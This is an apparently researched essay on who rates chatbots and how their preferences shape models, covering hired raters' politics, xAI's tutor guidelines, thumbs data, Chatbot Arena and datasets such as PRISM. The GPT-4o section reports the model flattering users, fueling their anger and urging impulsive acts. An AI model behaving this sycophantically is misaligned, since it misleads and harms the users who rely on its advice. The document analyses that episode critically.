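Very little is known about raters' politics. None of the rater surveys that OpenAI and Anthropic published covered political views, and Ryan and colleagues note that most human-written preference datasets since InstructGPT have not reported who the annotators were. Even PRISM, an academic dataset that records nine traits of its contributors, does not record their politics. Ali and colleagues did ask participants about their political orientation, but the participants were taking part in a study and did not work for a developer. The researchers acknowledge that conservatives were still under-represented.

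Without data on raters' politics, people infer them from the models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* states that political imbalance in tuned models seems to be associated with evaluators' demographics, citing another study and presenting no figures of its own. That may be true, but inferring raters' politics from a model's lean assumes that their politics show up in the model, which is what needs to be shown.

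OpenAI's screening favored applicants who agreed with its researchers about sensitive passages, so raters' private politics are also a poor guide to their labels. Applicants who could predict the researchers' judgments would have passed whatever their own politics.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also argues that a model's answers can be balanced even if no individual rater is, provided that raters with opposing views all contribute. The mathematics only partly supports this. If liberal and conservative raters split evenly on a pair of answers, the reward model learns to score the two equally, and reinforcement learning leaves the chatbot's preference between them unchanged. A politically balanced pool would therefore leave any lean from pretraining in place. To correct the lean, a developer would need to recruit a pool that leaned the other way or instruct raters to penalize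 it.

### xAI's instructions to its tutors

Elon Musk's company xAI has reportedly tried to use rater guidelines to influence the politics of its chatbot, Grok. In February 2025, Business Insider described internal documents for training xAI's raters, whom the company calls tutors, and conversations with seven current and former employees. According to *Inside Grok's war on woke*, BusinessGhana's repost of that report, xAI told tutors in one document to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". Sample prompts for Grok included whether it is possible to be racist against white people and whether it would be acceptable to misgender Caitlyn Jenner, a transgender celebrity, to prevent a nuclear apocalypse.

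CBS News, which also draws on Business Insider, reports that Grok was not supposed to "impose an opinion that confirms or denies a user's bias", so the instructions did not simply favor the right. But Grok was also supposed to avoid claiming that both sides of a debate had merit when they did not. A tutor deciding when that was the case, having just read a warning about woke ideology, would have a fair idea of what the company expected. Built In's *Everything You Need to Know About xAI, the Company Behind Grok* adds that reviewers had instructions to challenge answers on feminism, socialism and other progressive topics.

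These reports are good evidence that a developer can try to set a model's politics through guidelines. A left-wing tutor who wanted to keep her job would presumably have marked down the same answers as a right-wing one. The reports are much weaker evidence that the attempt worked, because they don't compare Grok trained with and without the instructions.

When the psychologist Jordan Peterson complained of "woke" answers from Grok, Musk blamed its pretraining, replying that it had learned from an internet "overrun with woke nonsense", according to TechCentral. In *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers*, Francis quotes the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati as saying that Grok's politics were "not that easy to control" and that it criticized Musk daily.

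Grok's answers later differed from its rivals' on some questions. Fox News' *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform* describes screenshots that Musk posted of Grok 4.20, a version xAI has since replaced. Asked whether America is on stolen land, Grok answered no, while ChatGPT and Claude said yes. Musk chose the examples, and they don't show whether tutors caused the difference. xAI could also have changed the pretraining text or the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer adds to every conversation.

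In the same article, OpenAI says that, by its own measurement, fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show detectable political bias. The measurement was based partly on everyday use, in which most questions are not political, so ChatGPT could still show a clear political lean in answering the few that are.

### How much of the lean comes from raters?

The best argument for blaming raters is that OpenAI's larger models moved towards the views of liberal and educated Americans at the training stage that introduces human feedback, and the company's known raters were mostly young graduates. Ali and colleagues also showed that changing only the raters changes the resulting model, in the same direction across seven models. Reinforcement learning can turn a modest majority among raters into near-certainty in the model, so a slight lean among raters would be enough. Nobody has ruled out raters'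 influence on any commercial chatbot, because only the companies have the labels.

However, researchers have produced both kinds of shift without human raters choosing between answers. Training on GPT-4's labels moved three chatbots towards American opinion, and training on facts alone gave reward models a left-leaning score. Different base models trained on identical labels ended up with different values. Most of OpenAI's raters were not American, they had to agree with its researchers, and they judged few prompts on political subjects. The one experiment that varied raters' politics found differences of about five points in emotional tone.

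Raters' political opinions are probably a minor cause of the left or right lean that people notice in chatbots. Pretraining text and the developer's choice of what to reward probably account for more of it. Raters' backgrounds may matter more for a model's manner, such as how much sympathy an answer shows or which joke counts as an insult, because guidelines cover these in less detail and raters judge them in almost every conversation.

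No study supports putting a percentage on how much raters' nationality, education or politics affects the models. Measuring the effect of politics would take an experiment in which liberal and conservative raters judged the same political answers under the same guidelines, and the resulting models then answered the Pew questions. A developer could run it with its existing vendors, but would first have to ask the raters how they vote.

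## Users as raters: thumbs buttons and Chatbot Arena votes

Some people whose judgments train chatbots never signed up as raters. Users of Reddit and the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange had voted on one another's posts for years before ChatGPT, and developers turned those votes into preference labels.

In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic trained a reward model on pairs of posts ranked by Reddit and Stack Exchange users' votes, among other public data, before training it on crowd workers' comparisons. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) had described the method. Each Stack Exchange answer got a score equal to the base-2 logarithm of its upvotes plus one, rounded to a whole number, with an extra point if the asker accepted it. An answer with 7 upvotes scores 3 and one with 15 scores 4, so the asker's acceptance adds about as much as doubling the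 upvotes.

Meta also used website votes for Llama 2. Alongside 1.4 million comparisons by Meta's hired raters, Touvron and colleagues kept public data that included about a million pairs of Stack Exchange answers and a smaller set of Reddit comments.

Upvotes also depend on timing, because an earlier comment has more time to collect them. Stanford's Reddit dataset accounts for this by including only pairs in which the later comment had more votes. It can't correct for who voted, because the sites show vote totals but not names. Developers who train on upvotes therefore have no rater identifiers.

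### Thumbs buttons

ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini all have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under their answers. Users who click them are rating answers to their own questions, whereas for InstructGPT, OpenAI's customers supplied many of the prompts and hired raters judged the answers. Users usually see only one answer to each question, although ChatGPT sometimes shows two and lets them pick the better one.

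As of 2025, OpenAI could train on conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts unless users opted out, but it excluded business accounts by default. OpenAI warned on its help pages that clicking a thumbs button could add the whole conversation to the training data, even if the user had opted out. The same year, Anthropic gave personal Claude users a similar choice, with the switch preset to allow training. People who use a chatbot through their employer are therefore probably under-represented in this data.

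OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a post from April 2025, gives ChatGPT's audience as 500 million people a week but not the share who click the thumbs buttons. If one in a thousand clicked once a week, OpenAI would collect 500,000 weekly judgments and exceed the total from Llama 2's hired raters within three weeks.

Users who click the thumbs buttons may not be representative of all users. Suppose 1,000 people get the same answer and 900 of them like it. If 1% of the satisfied people click thumbs-up and 10% of the dissatisfied ones click thumbs-down, the developer will see nine favorable clicks and ten unfavorable ones. It could correct for this if it knew both clicking rates, but people who don't click leave no direct record of what they thought.

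### The GPT-4o update

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI started rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's second and longer account of the episode, the new version flattered users, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, an outside account, describes this behavior, called sycophancy, as tailoring answers to "exploit quirks in the human evaluators" without improving the answers.

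OpenAI trains ChatGPT on several weighted reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs data, changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

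An invented example shows how a change in weights could do this. The would-be baker asks ChatGPT about her plan, and one possible answer calls it inspired without mentioning any risks. Suppose the primary signal scores this answer 1 point below a candid one, and the thumbs signal scores it 2 points above. With a weight of 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.2 on the thumbs signal, the flattering answer scores 0.4 points lower overall, but with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 it scores 0.2 points higher. OpenAI did not publish its actual weights.

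The tests before launch mostly looked good, and the small number of users who were shown the update seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly "off", though they were more concerned about its tone than about flattery. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy then. It chose to believe the users, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began returning everyone to the earlier version, which took about a day.

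OpenAI trained the model partly on thumbs data and then judged it partly by the thumbs it received from test users, so the test had the same blind spot as the training. In 2019 Ziegler and colleagues had called it perilous to test a model on the people who had trained it. OpenAI's test users were probably not the people whose clicks were in the training data, but they were making the same sort of judgment, a quick reaction to an answer about themselves.

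Users also rated responses early, before they could see the long-term results. A student who leaves medical school after ChatGPT praises her plan may click thumbs-up months before she learns whether leaving was a good decision. In its first post, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily but did not explain how it would measure this.

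Hired raters have less reason to enjoy flattery, because it is usually aimed at someone else, but they are not immune to it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists sycophancy among the problems of training on human evaluators and says it gets worse in larger models. OpenAI did not say whether hired raters' labels were part of its primary reward signal. It also called its explanation an early assessment and published no comparison with a model trained without the thumbs signal. The episode is therefore good evidence that users can approve of a bad update, but weaker evidence that their clicks caused it.

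OpenAI said it would block future launches over problems with a model's behavior, even when user tests look good. It also planned to let some users opt in to testing new versions early. These testers would be even more self-selected than the people who click the thumbs buttons.

### How a Chatbot Arena vote works

Chatbot Arena is a website where anyone can compare two chatbots and vote for the better one. Researchers, mostly at the University of California, Berkeley, opened it in April 2023 and later described it in *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024). A visitor types any prompt she likes and gets answers from two unnamed models chosen by the site. She can keep chatting with both before she votes for one of them, calls it a tie or marks both answers as bad. Only then does the site show her the models' names. Chiang and colleagues discarded conversations that mentioned a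 model or its maker, since a voter who knows which model she is judging might vote on its reputation.

The site turns votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which also underlies the reward model's formula. Here each chatbot has a single score, ξ, for all its answers:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^(ξ_B − ξ_A))

A chatbot that wins three out of four battles against another gets a score that is higher by log 3, or about 1.1. The site then converts the scores to a scale like chess Elo ratings, on which every 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten. A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the votes, and an 11-point lead about 52%. Like the reward model, the formula has no term for the person voting.

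Chiang and colleagues had collected 243,329 votes from 90,051 users by January 2024. Arena (2026), as the company behind the site is now called, lists an April 2025 post that put the total above 3 million. The company's chief executive reported a total of over 82 million by June 2026 (Angelopoulos, in *$100M in eight months*). That figure covers the whole platform, which also ranks image, video and coding models. The only separate count available for the main text leaderboard, about 5.8 million in April 2026, comes from a marketing blog, Messenger Bot's *Chatbot Arena Explained* (2026).

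Angelopoulos also reports more than 700 million conversations. If each vote belonged to a different conversation, about one conversation in nine would have led to a vote. But some of those conversations took place in a mode that has no vote buttons.

### Who votes

Chiang and colleagues expected the voters to be mainly "LLM hobbyists and researchers" and warned that this could bias the results, but they did not report a survey of voters. Arena's *FAQ* describes a "diverse global community" of enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users, but gives no numbers for these groups or for voters' ages or nationalities.

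The early figures average 2.7 votes per user, so the votes were probably spread far more widely than the labels in the paid pools at OpenAI and Anthropic. Some people may have voted much more often, though. Chiang and colleagues easily found 25 ordinary users with at least 50 votes each, and Arena lets people vote as often as they like.

Chatbot Arena voters take no screening test. Chiang and colleagues tried a statistical check that compares a person's votes with earlier votes on the same pairs of models. They ran it on 25 people they had identified by hand as abusing the site, for example by sending "hi" a hundred times, and on 25 ordinary users. At one setting, it caught 13 of the abusers and wrongly flagged one ordinary user. The check might also flag someone whose honest taste consistently differed from the crowd's.

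To check the quality of Chatbot Arena's votes, Chiang and colleagues had two Berkeley graduate students judge 160 comparisons between GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model, and a weaker model. The students spent three to five minutes on each and checked facts online. Voters agreed with the students between 73% and 83% of the time, while the students agreed with each other 79% or 90% of the time, depending on the weaker model. The researchers concluded that the votes were of decent quality and attributed most of the gap between the two agreement rates to voters overlooking factual errors.

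The agreement figures are less impressive than they look because GPT-4-Turbo usually won. Against the middle-sized Llama 2 chatbot, voters picked it 81.2% of the time and one of the students picked it 89.4% of the time. Two people who chose it at those rates without reading the answers would agree on about 74.6% of battles, ignoring ties. The voters and that student actually agreed on 72.8%. In the other three comparisons between voters and students, agreement was about 5 to 12 percentage points above the rate expected by chance.

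Surge AI rechecked 500 Chatbot Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. It argued that voters favor answers that look impressive over answers that are correct. Surge has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells the work of hired raters, and its disagreement with voters doesn't show which side was wrong. But Chiang and colleagues also found that voters missed errors, and Arena now adjusts its rankings for style.

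Voters may also change over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) uses the site to study people's rising standards, since many models in the Arena stay fixed while a changing public judges them for months. If standards do rise, old and new votes for the same model are not fully comparable.

### *The Leaderboard Illusion*

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed criticism of Chatbot Arena. It combines records of 2 million battles between January 2024 and April 2025, covering 243 models from 42 developers. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models, and the team began the study after noticing that one of those models seemed to appear less often than its rivals.

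Developers could enter unreleased models under code names and publish only the score of the one they released. Singh and colleagues counted 27 such models from Meta in the months before it launched Llama 4, and 16 more on the site's separate leaderboard for models that read images. Google had 10 on the main site. Academic laboratories had none. (The abstract of the conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* attributes the 27 to "one provider", without naming Meta.)

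Picking the best of several scores inflates the result even when the models are equally good. The researchers entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. They also simulated the effect but reported it inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one part of the paper and about 50 points from testing 20 in another.

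In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena's organizers said the simulated gain depended on a spread of scores that the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. They estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as new votes arrived. They also pointed out that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, and that the site's testing policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to every developer.

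Both sides have a point about the identical copies. The difference between their scores was noise, but a developer can benefit from noise by publishing the higher score. With a margin of about 20 points either way, the best of 27 equally good models would score roughly 20 points too high on average until new votes corrected it. The organizers have the stronger argument about the size of this advantage, which is modest, since a 20-point lead over an equally good rival implies winning about 53% of votes.

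The dispute over the score overlooks that voters can shape a product without any label going into a reward model. This happens if the 27 models differ in style and the developer releases the one voters prefer. Willison criticized the organizers' first reply for not addressing cherry-picking, which he thinks encourages developers to game the site. Surge AI describes a version of Llama 4, tuned by Meta to do well there, that responded to a request for the time with bullet points, bold text and emojis instead of a simple answer.

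| Question | Singh and colleagues | LMArena |
|---|---|---|
| How much data went to open models? | 29.7% to 83 models that anyone can download, and 8.9% to 41 models that are fully open-source | 40.9% to open models of both kinds |
| Why do some models appear more often? | The site favors big companies: a Google or OpenAI model was in up to 34% of a day's battles, and one from the startup Reka in at most 3.3% | The site shows the best models more often to please users |
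| How were models retired? | 205 of 243 disappeared without notice, but only 47 were officially listed | It will mark retired models clearly |

*The Leaderboard Illusion* and Chatbot Arena's organizers nearly agree on how much of the data went to proprietary models. The paper's two categories of non-proprietary models add up to 38.6%, close to the organizers' figure, so proprietary models received about 60% on either count.

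### From votes to training data

These shares matter to the question of who rates chatbots because developers can learn from the data. Under the site's 2024 policy, a developer could request the battles that included its model's answers in order to improve the model (LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, 2024). Singh and colleagues report that such requests cover only 20% of a model's data, but a developer that runs its model on its own servers sees every prompt the site sends to it.

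The researchers tested how much Arena data could help by training versions of a model on mixtures with different amounts of it. The version trained without Arena data won 23.5% of its comparisons on ArenaHard, a test built from the site's prompts, while the version trained on a mixture with 70% Arena data won 49.9%. Arena's organizers objected that the result is weak evidence about human voters, because ArenaHard has 500 fixed prompts and another language model does the judging. But the data helped much less on other tasks, which suggests that the model had learned what kinds of prompts Arena's users send and what kinds of answers do well on them.

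Arena's *How It Works* now tells voters that the company shares some of their feedback with developers "to help them build better models for people like you". According to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026), Arena started selling evaluations to AI companies and others in September 2025, and its annualized revenue had reached $100 million by June 2026, though customers pay by use rather than by subscription. Developers don't publish how much Arena data they use to train their models.

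### Users and hired raters

| | Hired raters | Users who click thumbs | Arena voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks them | Vendors and developers, often with a test | They pick themselves | They pick themselves |
| Whose question they judge | Usually a stranger's, sometimes their own | Their own | Their own, perhaps invented to test the models |
| What they get | Pay, and more work if the developer is satisfied | Possibly a better chatbot later | Free use of leading models |
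| Instructions | Detailed guidelines | None beyond the buttons | None beyond the buttons |
| Published demographics | A few surveys | None in OpenAI's two accounts | None in Arena's FAQ |

Users know better than any hired rater what they wanted from an answer, but they are often less able to tell whether it is true, since many ask because they don't know. The graduate students in Chiang and colleagues' study needed several minutes and a search engine for each judgment, and few users are likely to do the same. Hired raters can check facts if a developer pays for their time, and some of them also review real ChatGPT conversations.

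Paid work pushes raters towards what the developer wants, whereas users can disagree without risking a job. But users also have a personal stake in the answer. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are "to typical users on typical queries". Even that may be too strong a claim for Arena, because nobody has shown that its voters are typical users.

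### Does feedback from almost every country make the pool diverse?

The strongest argument for users as raters is that there are many of them, in many countries. Arena had more than 5 million monthly users in 150 countries by early 2026, according to *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*, a profile by the investment-research company Sacra. Angelopoulos compares the site to a democracy and calls voting "the mechanism that allows us to represent people". But most democracies limit people to one vote each and keep a register of voters, while Arena allows unlimited votes and doesn't publish who cast them.

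Counting countries also gives equal weight to a country with a million voters and one with a single voter. Language shows the balance better. Chiang and colleagues counted 149 languages in their early data, but 77% of conversations were in English, 5% in Chinese and less than 2% in any other language. By the formula used earlier for the effective number of raters, that is about 1.7 effective languages. This is still more varied than the almost entirely English data from InstructGPT's and Anthropic's raters. English is also a poor guide to nationality, because many people in India or Nigeria would write to a chatbot in English.

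Drawing voters from many countries does not ensure that the resulting model reflects the views in each of them. Suppose 30% of voters in most countries side with the would-be baker's parents, but 90% do in a group of countries that supplies 5% of the votes. Including that group raises the parents' overall share from 30% to 33%. A reward model trained on those votes would reduce the baker's lead in reward score from 0.85 to about 0.71, and the chatbot would still side with the baker in every country.

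A developer could do better by recording where each vote came from and analyzing each country's votes separately. Arena already publishes separate rankings for some categories, such as coding and languages other than English. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI reached the related conclusion that a single default personality could not suit 500 million people from every culture, and promised to let users choose among several.

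## Open datasets that describe their contributors

Several published datasets include some description of the people who made the judgments, unlike thumbs data and Arena votes. The datasets differ in whom the researchers recruited and what they asked those people to do.

### Volunteers, safety raters and a vendor's workers

OpenAssistant, a project to build an open alternative to ChatGPT, relied on volunteers who played both the user and the chatbot, scored one another's messages and ranked competing replies. In *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023), Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues report that more than 13,500 volunteers wrote 161,443 messages and gave 461,292 quality ratings. The messages cover 35 languages, but Zhang and colleagues describe the dataset as predominantly English and Spanish.

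OpenAssistant also surveyed its contributors. Of those who answered, 89.1% were men, and the median age was 26. Anyone could join, yet the share of men was much higher than in the paid pools that OpenAI and Anthropic surveyed, where it ranged from 38% to 54%.

In *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), Google's researchers instead collected many opinions on a few conversations. In one part, 123 raters in the United States, balanced by gender, age and ethnicity, each judged the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. Each conversation therefore has 123 opinions, compared with three in LaMDA's safety data, so a researcher can check whether older women, for example, object more often than young men. DICES is mainly useful for testing, because its raters judged whether answers were safe rather than choosing between them.

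NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets are closer to commercial practice. For HelpSteer2 (2024), raters working through Scale AI scored about 10,000 pairs of answers on five qualities, including helpfulness and correctness. At least three people scored each answer. HelpSteer3 (2025) has more than 40,000 comparisons, adds science, coding and several languages, and includes raters' written explanations of their choices. The data show how much raters disagreed, but they don't link scores to rater profiles, so nobody can tell whether disagreement was related to nationality or age.

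### PRISM

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues linked every rating to a profile of the person who gave it. In late 2023 they recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, through Prolific and paid them £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average.

The researchers matched their British and American samples, which needed at least 300 people each, to each country's census on age, gender and ethnicity. Prolific's workers outside those two countries are still mostly European or North American, so the researchers ran 33 separate national studies with quotas to give each region of the world a similar share of participants.

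Participants first described themselves and their values and wrote instructions for an imaginary chatbot. Each then held six conversations: two about anything, two about something that mattered to them, and two about a subject that divided people in their community. Up to four models answered each opening message. Participants rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" that showed no numbers, and continued with the model they had rated highest. They had no guidelines on what made an answer good.

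The researchers used these profiles to rank the 21 models separately for different groups. Their ranking method, which is related to the one Google developed for web pages, gives a model a high score for beating other high-scoring models.

| Model | Rank among all participants | Rank within one group |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 2nd | 6th in the United States |
| Llama 2, smallest version (Meta) | 7th | 14th in Asia |
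| Mistral 7B (Mistral) | 14th | 7th in Africa |

(The group ranks are calculated from the overall rank and the published change.)

A developer that chose between these models by asking only Americans would therefore get a different answer from one that asked only Africans. But some of the difference between regions is probably noise. When Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 participants at random, the collective preference was spread fairly evenly among the top ten models. The countries other than the UK and US had at most 900 participants combined, so several of the regional rankings are probably based on not many more than 100 people.

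Differences in what people asked could also explain part of why model rankings vary by region. Zephyr, a small open model, did well on controversial subjects but not in unguided conversations, while Anthropic's Claude 2 did the reverse. Americans asked about abortion more often than people in any other region. A model that handles abortion badly could therefore rank lower in the US even if people everywhere would judge the same answer the same way.

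Kirk and colleagues found that gender, age, religion and similar traits partly predicted the topics people raised, but people from different backgrounds often asked about the same things. One cluster of near-identical questions about whether God exists came from seven religious and seven irreligious participants, whose ratings still differed.

PRISM's rankings also differed from Chatbot Arena's. OpenAI's GPT models did markedly worse in PRISM, and open models such as Zephyr did better. The researchers suggest that differences in topics, participants and incentives may all have contributed. For instance, Arena's early voters asked more about coding. In PRISM, refusals lowered a model's score and longer answers raised it, but such features explained only about 6% of the variation in ratings.

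### Who gets to choose the model?

Kirk and colleagues then simulated what happens when a small group picks one model for everyone. They drew groups from the American sample, took the model each group rated highest on average, and measured how well that model suited other Americans. They did the same for the UK.

Groups of 10, 20 or 50 people tended to choose worse models than groups of 100. In the American sample, 100 men chose models that were worse for the whole population than those chosen by 100 people drawn from the full sample. A group of 100 white people chose models that were slightly better for the whole population, but worse for people who were not white. This may be because white people are the majority, so an all-white group identifies the majority's favorite more reliably. A developer who looked only at average satisfaction would then have a reason to prefer the less diverse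 group.

The most popular model in the American sample was the favorite 45% of the time when people saw it alongside other models, so even the best choice left most people with a model they liked less than an alternative.

These experiments used each group's ratings to choose between finished models, not to train new ones. They show that a group's composition affects which model wins, but a reward model trained on the same people's ratings might capture much less of the differences between them.

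### When the answers are too alike

Raters can only express a preference if the answers differ in a way they care about. Suppose the would-be baker gets four answers that all treat the decision as hers alone. A rater who thinks her parents should have a say must still pick one. His label will record which wording he liked, so the data won't be more diverse even though the pool of raters is.

Zhang and colleagues commissioned the polling company YouGov to survey 3,000 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among four answers to everyday requests, such as a request for productivity tips. The researchers had selected three of the answers to express different values, and the fourth was the default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3.

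They used two scales from the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular values. The other runs from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which stress personal autonomy and tolerance.

In all five countries, people's choices spread across both scales. The distributions looked much alike, so nationality was a weak predictor of what a person would prefer on these everyday requests. When 21 language models answered the same requests in English, their answers fell almost entirely on the secular and self-expressive side, in a range that covered only 41% of people's scores.

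That figure probably overstates how dissatisfied people would be with ordinary chatbots, because the main analysis excludes every case where someone chose Llama's default answer. Americans chose it 61% of the time and Indians 35%. Its popularity is hard to interpret because it often resembled another option, but many people were evidently content with it.

Developers usually produce the answers that raters compare by running one model several times with some randomness, or by running several models. Zhang and colleagues found that these answers vary too little. On average, only 15% of sets of four answers included a traditional answer, and 30% included a survival-oriented one. When the researchers asked a model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values", the figures rose to 60% and 53%.

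The next experiment tested whether a model could learn a value from such data. The researchers had GPT-4o label answers to PRISM's opening prompts according to one value at a time, for example by always preferring traditional answers. They then trained Llama models on the labels and counted how often GPT-4o judged the trained model's answers closer to that value than the original model's. A model that had learned nothing would be judged closer about 50% of the time. The table gives the results for a small Llama model trained with direct preference optimization.

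| Value the labels favored | One model, standard sampling | 21 models, standard sampling | One model, asked for diverse values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Secular | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| Survival | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |
| Self-expression | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |

Using 21 models helped little, since they all tended to give the same kind of answer. The labels came from a simulated rater that always followed a single preference, yet training on standard answers still mostly failed to learn that preference. Real people care about many things at once, so their preferences would presumably be even harder to learn.

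But GPT-4o both produced the labels and judged the results, so the experiment does not show that diverse answers would help a model learn what actual people want. Zhang and colleagues say their evidence for the remedy is weaker than their evidence for the problem.

This may also explain why raters' backgrounds are hard to detect in chatbots. Raters in a pool could disagree strongly, but their disagreements would not affect the reward model if the answers they rated gave them nothing to disagree about.

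### Community Alignment's raters

Meta used the new method to collect the Community Alignment dataset in 2025. The 3,603 raters lived in the five countries of the YouGov survey, and 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. A vendor that Zhang and colleagues don't name paid them $28 to $90 an hour depending on country and education, many times what Remotasks paid Kenyans in early 2023.

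OpenAI had screened raters for agreement with its researchers, but Meta told its raters to rely on their own opinions and added, "Do not consider what you think the company or others might value."

Raters still had to show they were paying attention. In some training tasks, only one of the four answers was relevant to the request, while the others might offer a recipe, a joke or help with booking a cruise. Auditors also read samples of the raters' written explanations. The project removed more than 350 people for failing checks, including some it suspected of using AI to write their explanations.

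Community Alignment also asked raters about their politics. The table shows the full sample, before any balancing, with some categories combined.

| Country | Raters | Men | Aged 18–34 | Completed higher education | Left-leaning | Right-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 672 | 55% | 42% | 77% | 33% | 17% |
| France | 505 | 50% | 45% | 77% | 26% | 16% |
| Italy | 531 | 56% | 48% | 75% | 27% | 9% |
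| Brazil | 703 | 56% | 51% | 74% | 36% | 20% |
| India | 1,192 | 69% | 74% | 82% | 18% | 18% |

The remaining raters called themselves centrists, declined to answer or said they did not think of themselves in those terms. "Left" and "right" mean different things in Delhi and Rome, but left-leaning raters outnumbered right-leaning ones by about two to one in the United States and three to one in Italy. The raters worked through a commercial vendor, so their politics offer a rare hint about other paid pools, though a different vendor or a stricter test could attract different people.

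Meta gave the vendor targets for age, gender, ethnicity and education because it wanted raters who matched each country's users of generative AI. The vendor could usually invite the right mix of people but couldn't ensure they took part. Many raters over 55 struggled with the software and needed help by video call. Raters also needed some English, because the instructions were in English and the auditors wanted explanations they could read. The English requirement probably made it harder to find people with little schooling in Brazil or India.

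After a second round of recruitment, the researchers selected 2,215 raters who came close to their targets for age, gender and ethnicity. They found education too difficult to match and did not try to match politics. Balancing a pool on the usual census traits can leave its politics as skewed as before. In the American part of this balanced group, the share of left-leaning raters rose slightly, to 34%, and the share of right-leaning raters fell to 15%.

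Community Alignment has at least ten raters for each of 2,582 sets of prompts and answers, so researchers can measure disagreement about a single question. The typical rater held more than four times as many conversations as in PRISM (a few held many more, up to 249), which makes it easier to learn an individual's taste. But Meta wrote the shared prompts to avoid politics, health and human rights, among other subjects. Raters could raise politics in their own prompts, but other raters did not judge the same ones, so researchers can rarely use the dataset to measure disagreement on a political question.

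### Do raters have stable preferences?

Comparing groups of raters makes sense only if their answers reflect something that outlasts the task. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that the answers often don't. Political scientists have known since the 1960s that people will answer survey questions they have no opinion on, then answer differently a few months later.

Some participants in the PRISM and PluriHarms datasets gave different scores to the same text or to equivalent requests. PRISM includes 44 cases in which one person gave scores at least 15 points apart to the same answer from the same model. One participant rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. For PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful various requests to a chatbot were, from 0 to 100. One of them gave 100 to a request for ways to sabotage a nuclear reactor and 0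 to an equivalent request in other words.

It is harder to say how common this is. For PRISM, the main table of the Ghafouri paper reports conflicting scores in 19.9% of 683 similar pairs, while an appendix reports 54.9% of 43,933 pairs at the same similarity setting. The larger set may include different answers to the same prompt, which people have good reason to score differently.

According to the paper, removing inconsistent raters reverses the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. This result comes only from PluriHarms, so it applies to harm scores, not to choices between two answers.

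Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy. For each rater, they divided the variation in scores within a theme by the variation in random batches of that rater's scores, and they treated raters with a high ratio as inconsistent. They then repeatedly drew five raters from the full group, the more consistent half or the less consistent half, and checked whether the majority scored a prompt above 50.

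The appendix reports that the verdict changed for 17 prompts when the five raters came from the more consistent half and for 11 when they came from the less consistent half. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so 17 changes would be about 11%. The two counts add up to 28, or 18.7%, which may be how the published figure arose. If so, removing the inconsistent raters changed the verdict on only about 11% of prompts.

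The measure is also open to question. Suppose a rater reads one question about self-harm as coming from a worried parent and another as a request for methods, and scores them 10 and 90. Her scores vary widely within the theme, so she looks inconsistent, although she may have read more carefully than someone who gave both questions 80. The less consistent half of raters also gave scores about 13 points lower on average. Removing them makes the pool stricter, and nothing in the data shows that the stricter raters' opinions are more genuine. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

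### What inconsistency does to comparisons between groups

Random answers make real differences between groups look smaller. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another side with the would-be baker, and both groups answer at random 30% of the time. The observed shares would be 57% and 43%, a gap of 14 points instead of 20. Ali and colleagues found only a small difference between liberal and conservative raters, which could be an underestimate for this reason.

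Inconsistency could also create a false difference between groups if one group were more prone to it. Ghafouri and colleagues found little sign of this in PluriHarms, where gender, ethnicity, age, education and politics barely predicted who was inconsistent. A developer therefore could not weed out unreliable raters by their demographics, though with only 97 people in the analysis, small effects could have gone unnoticed.

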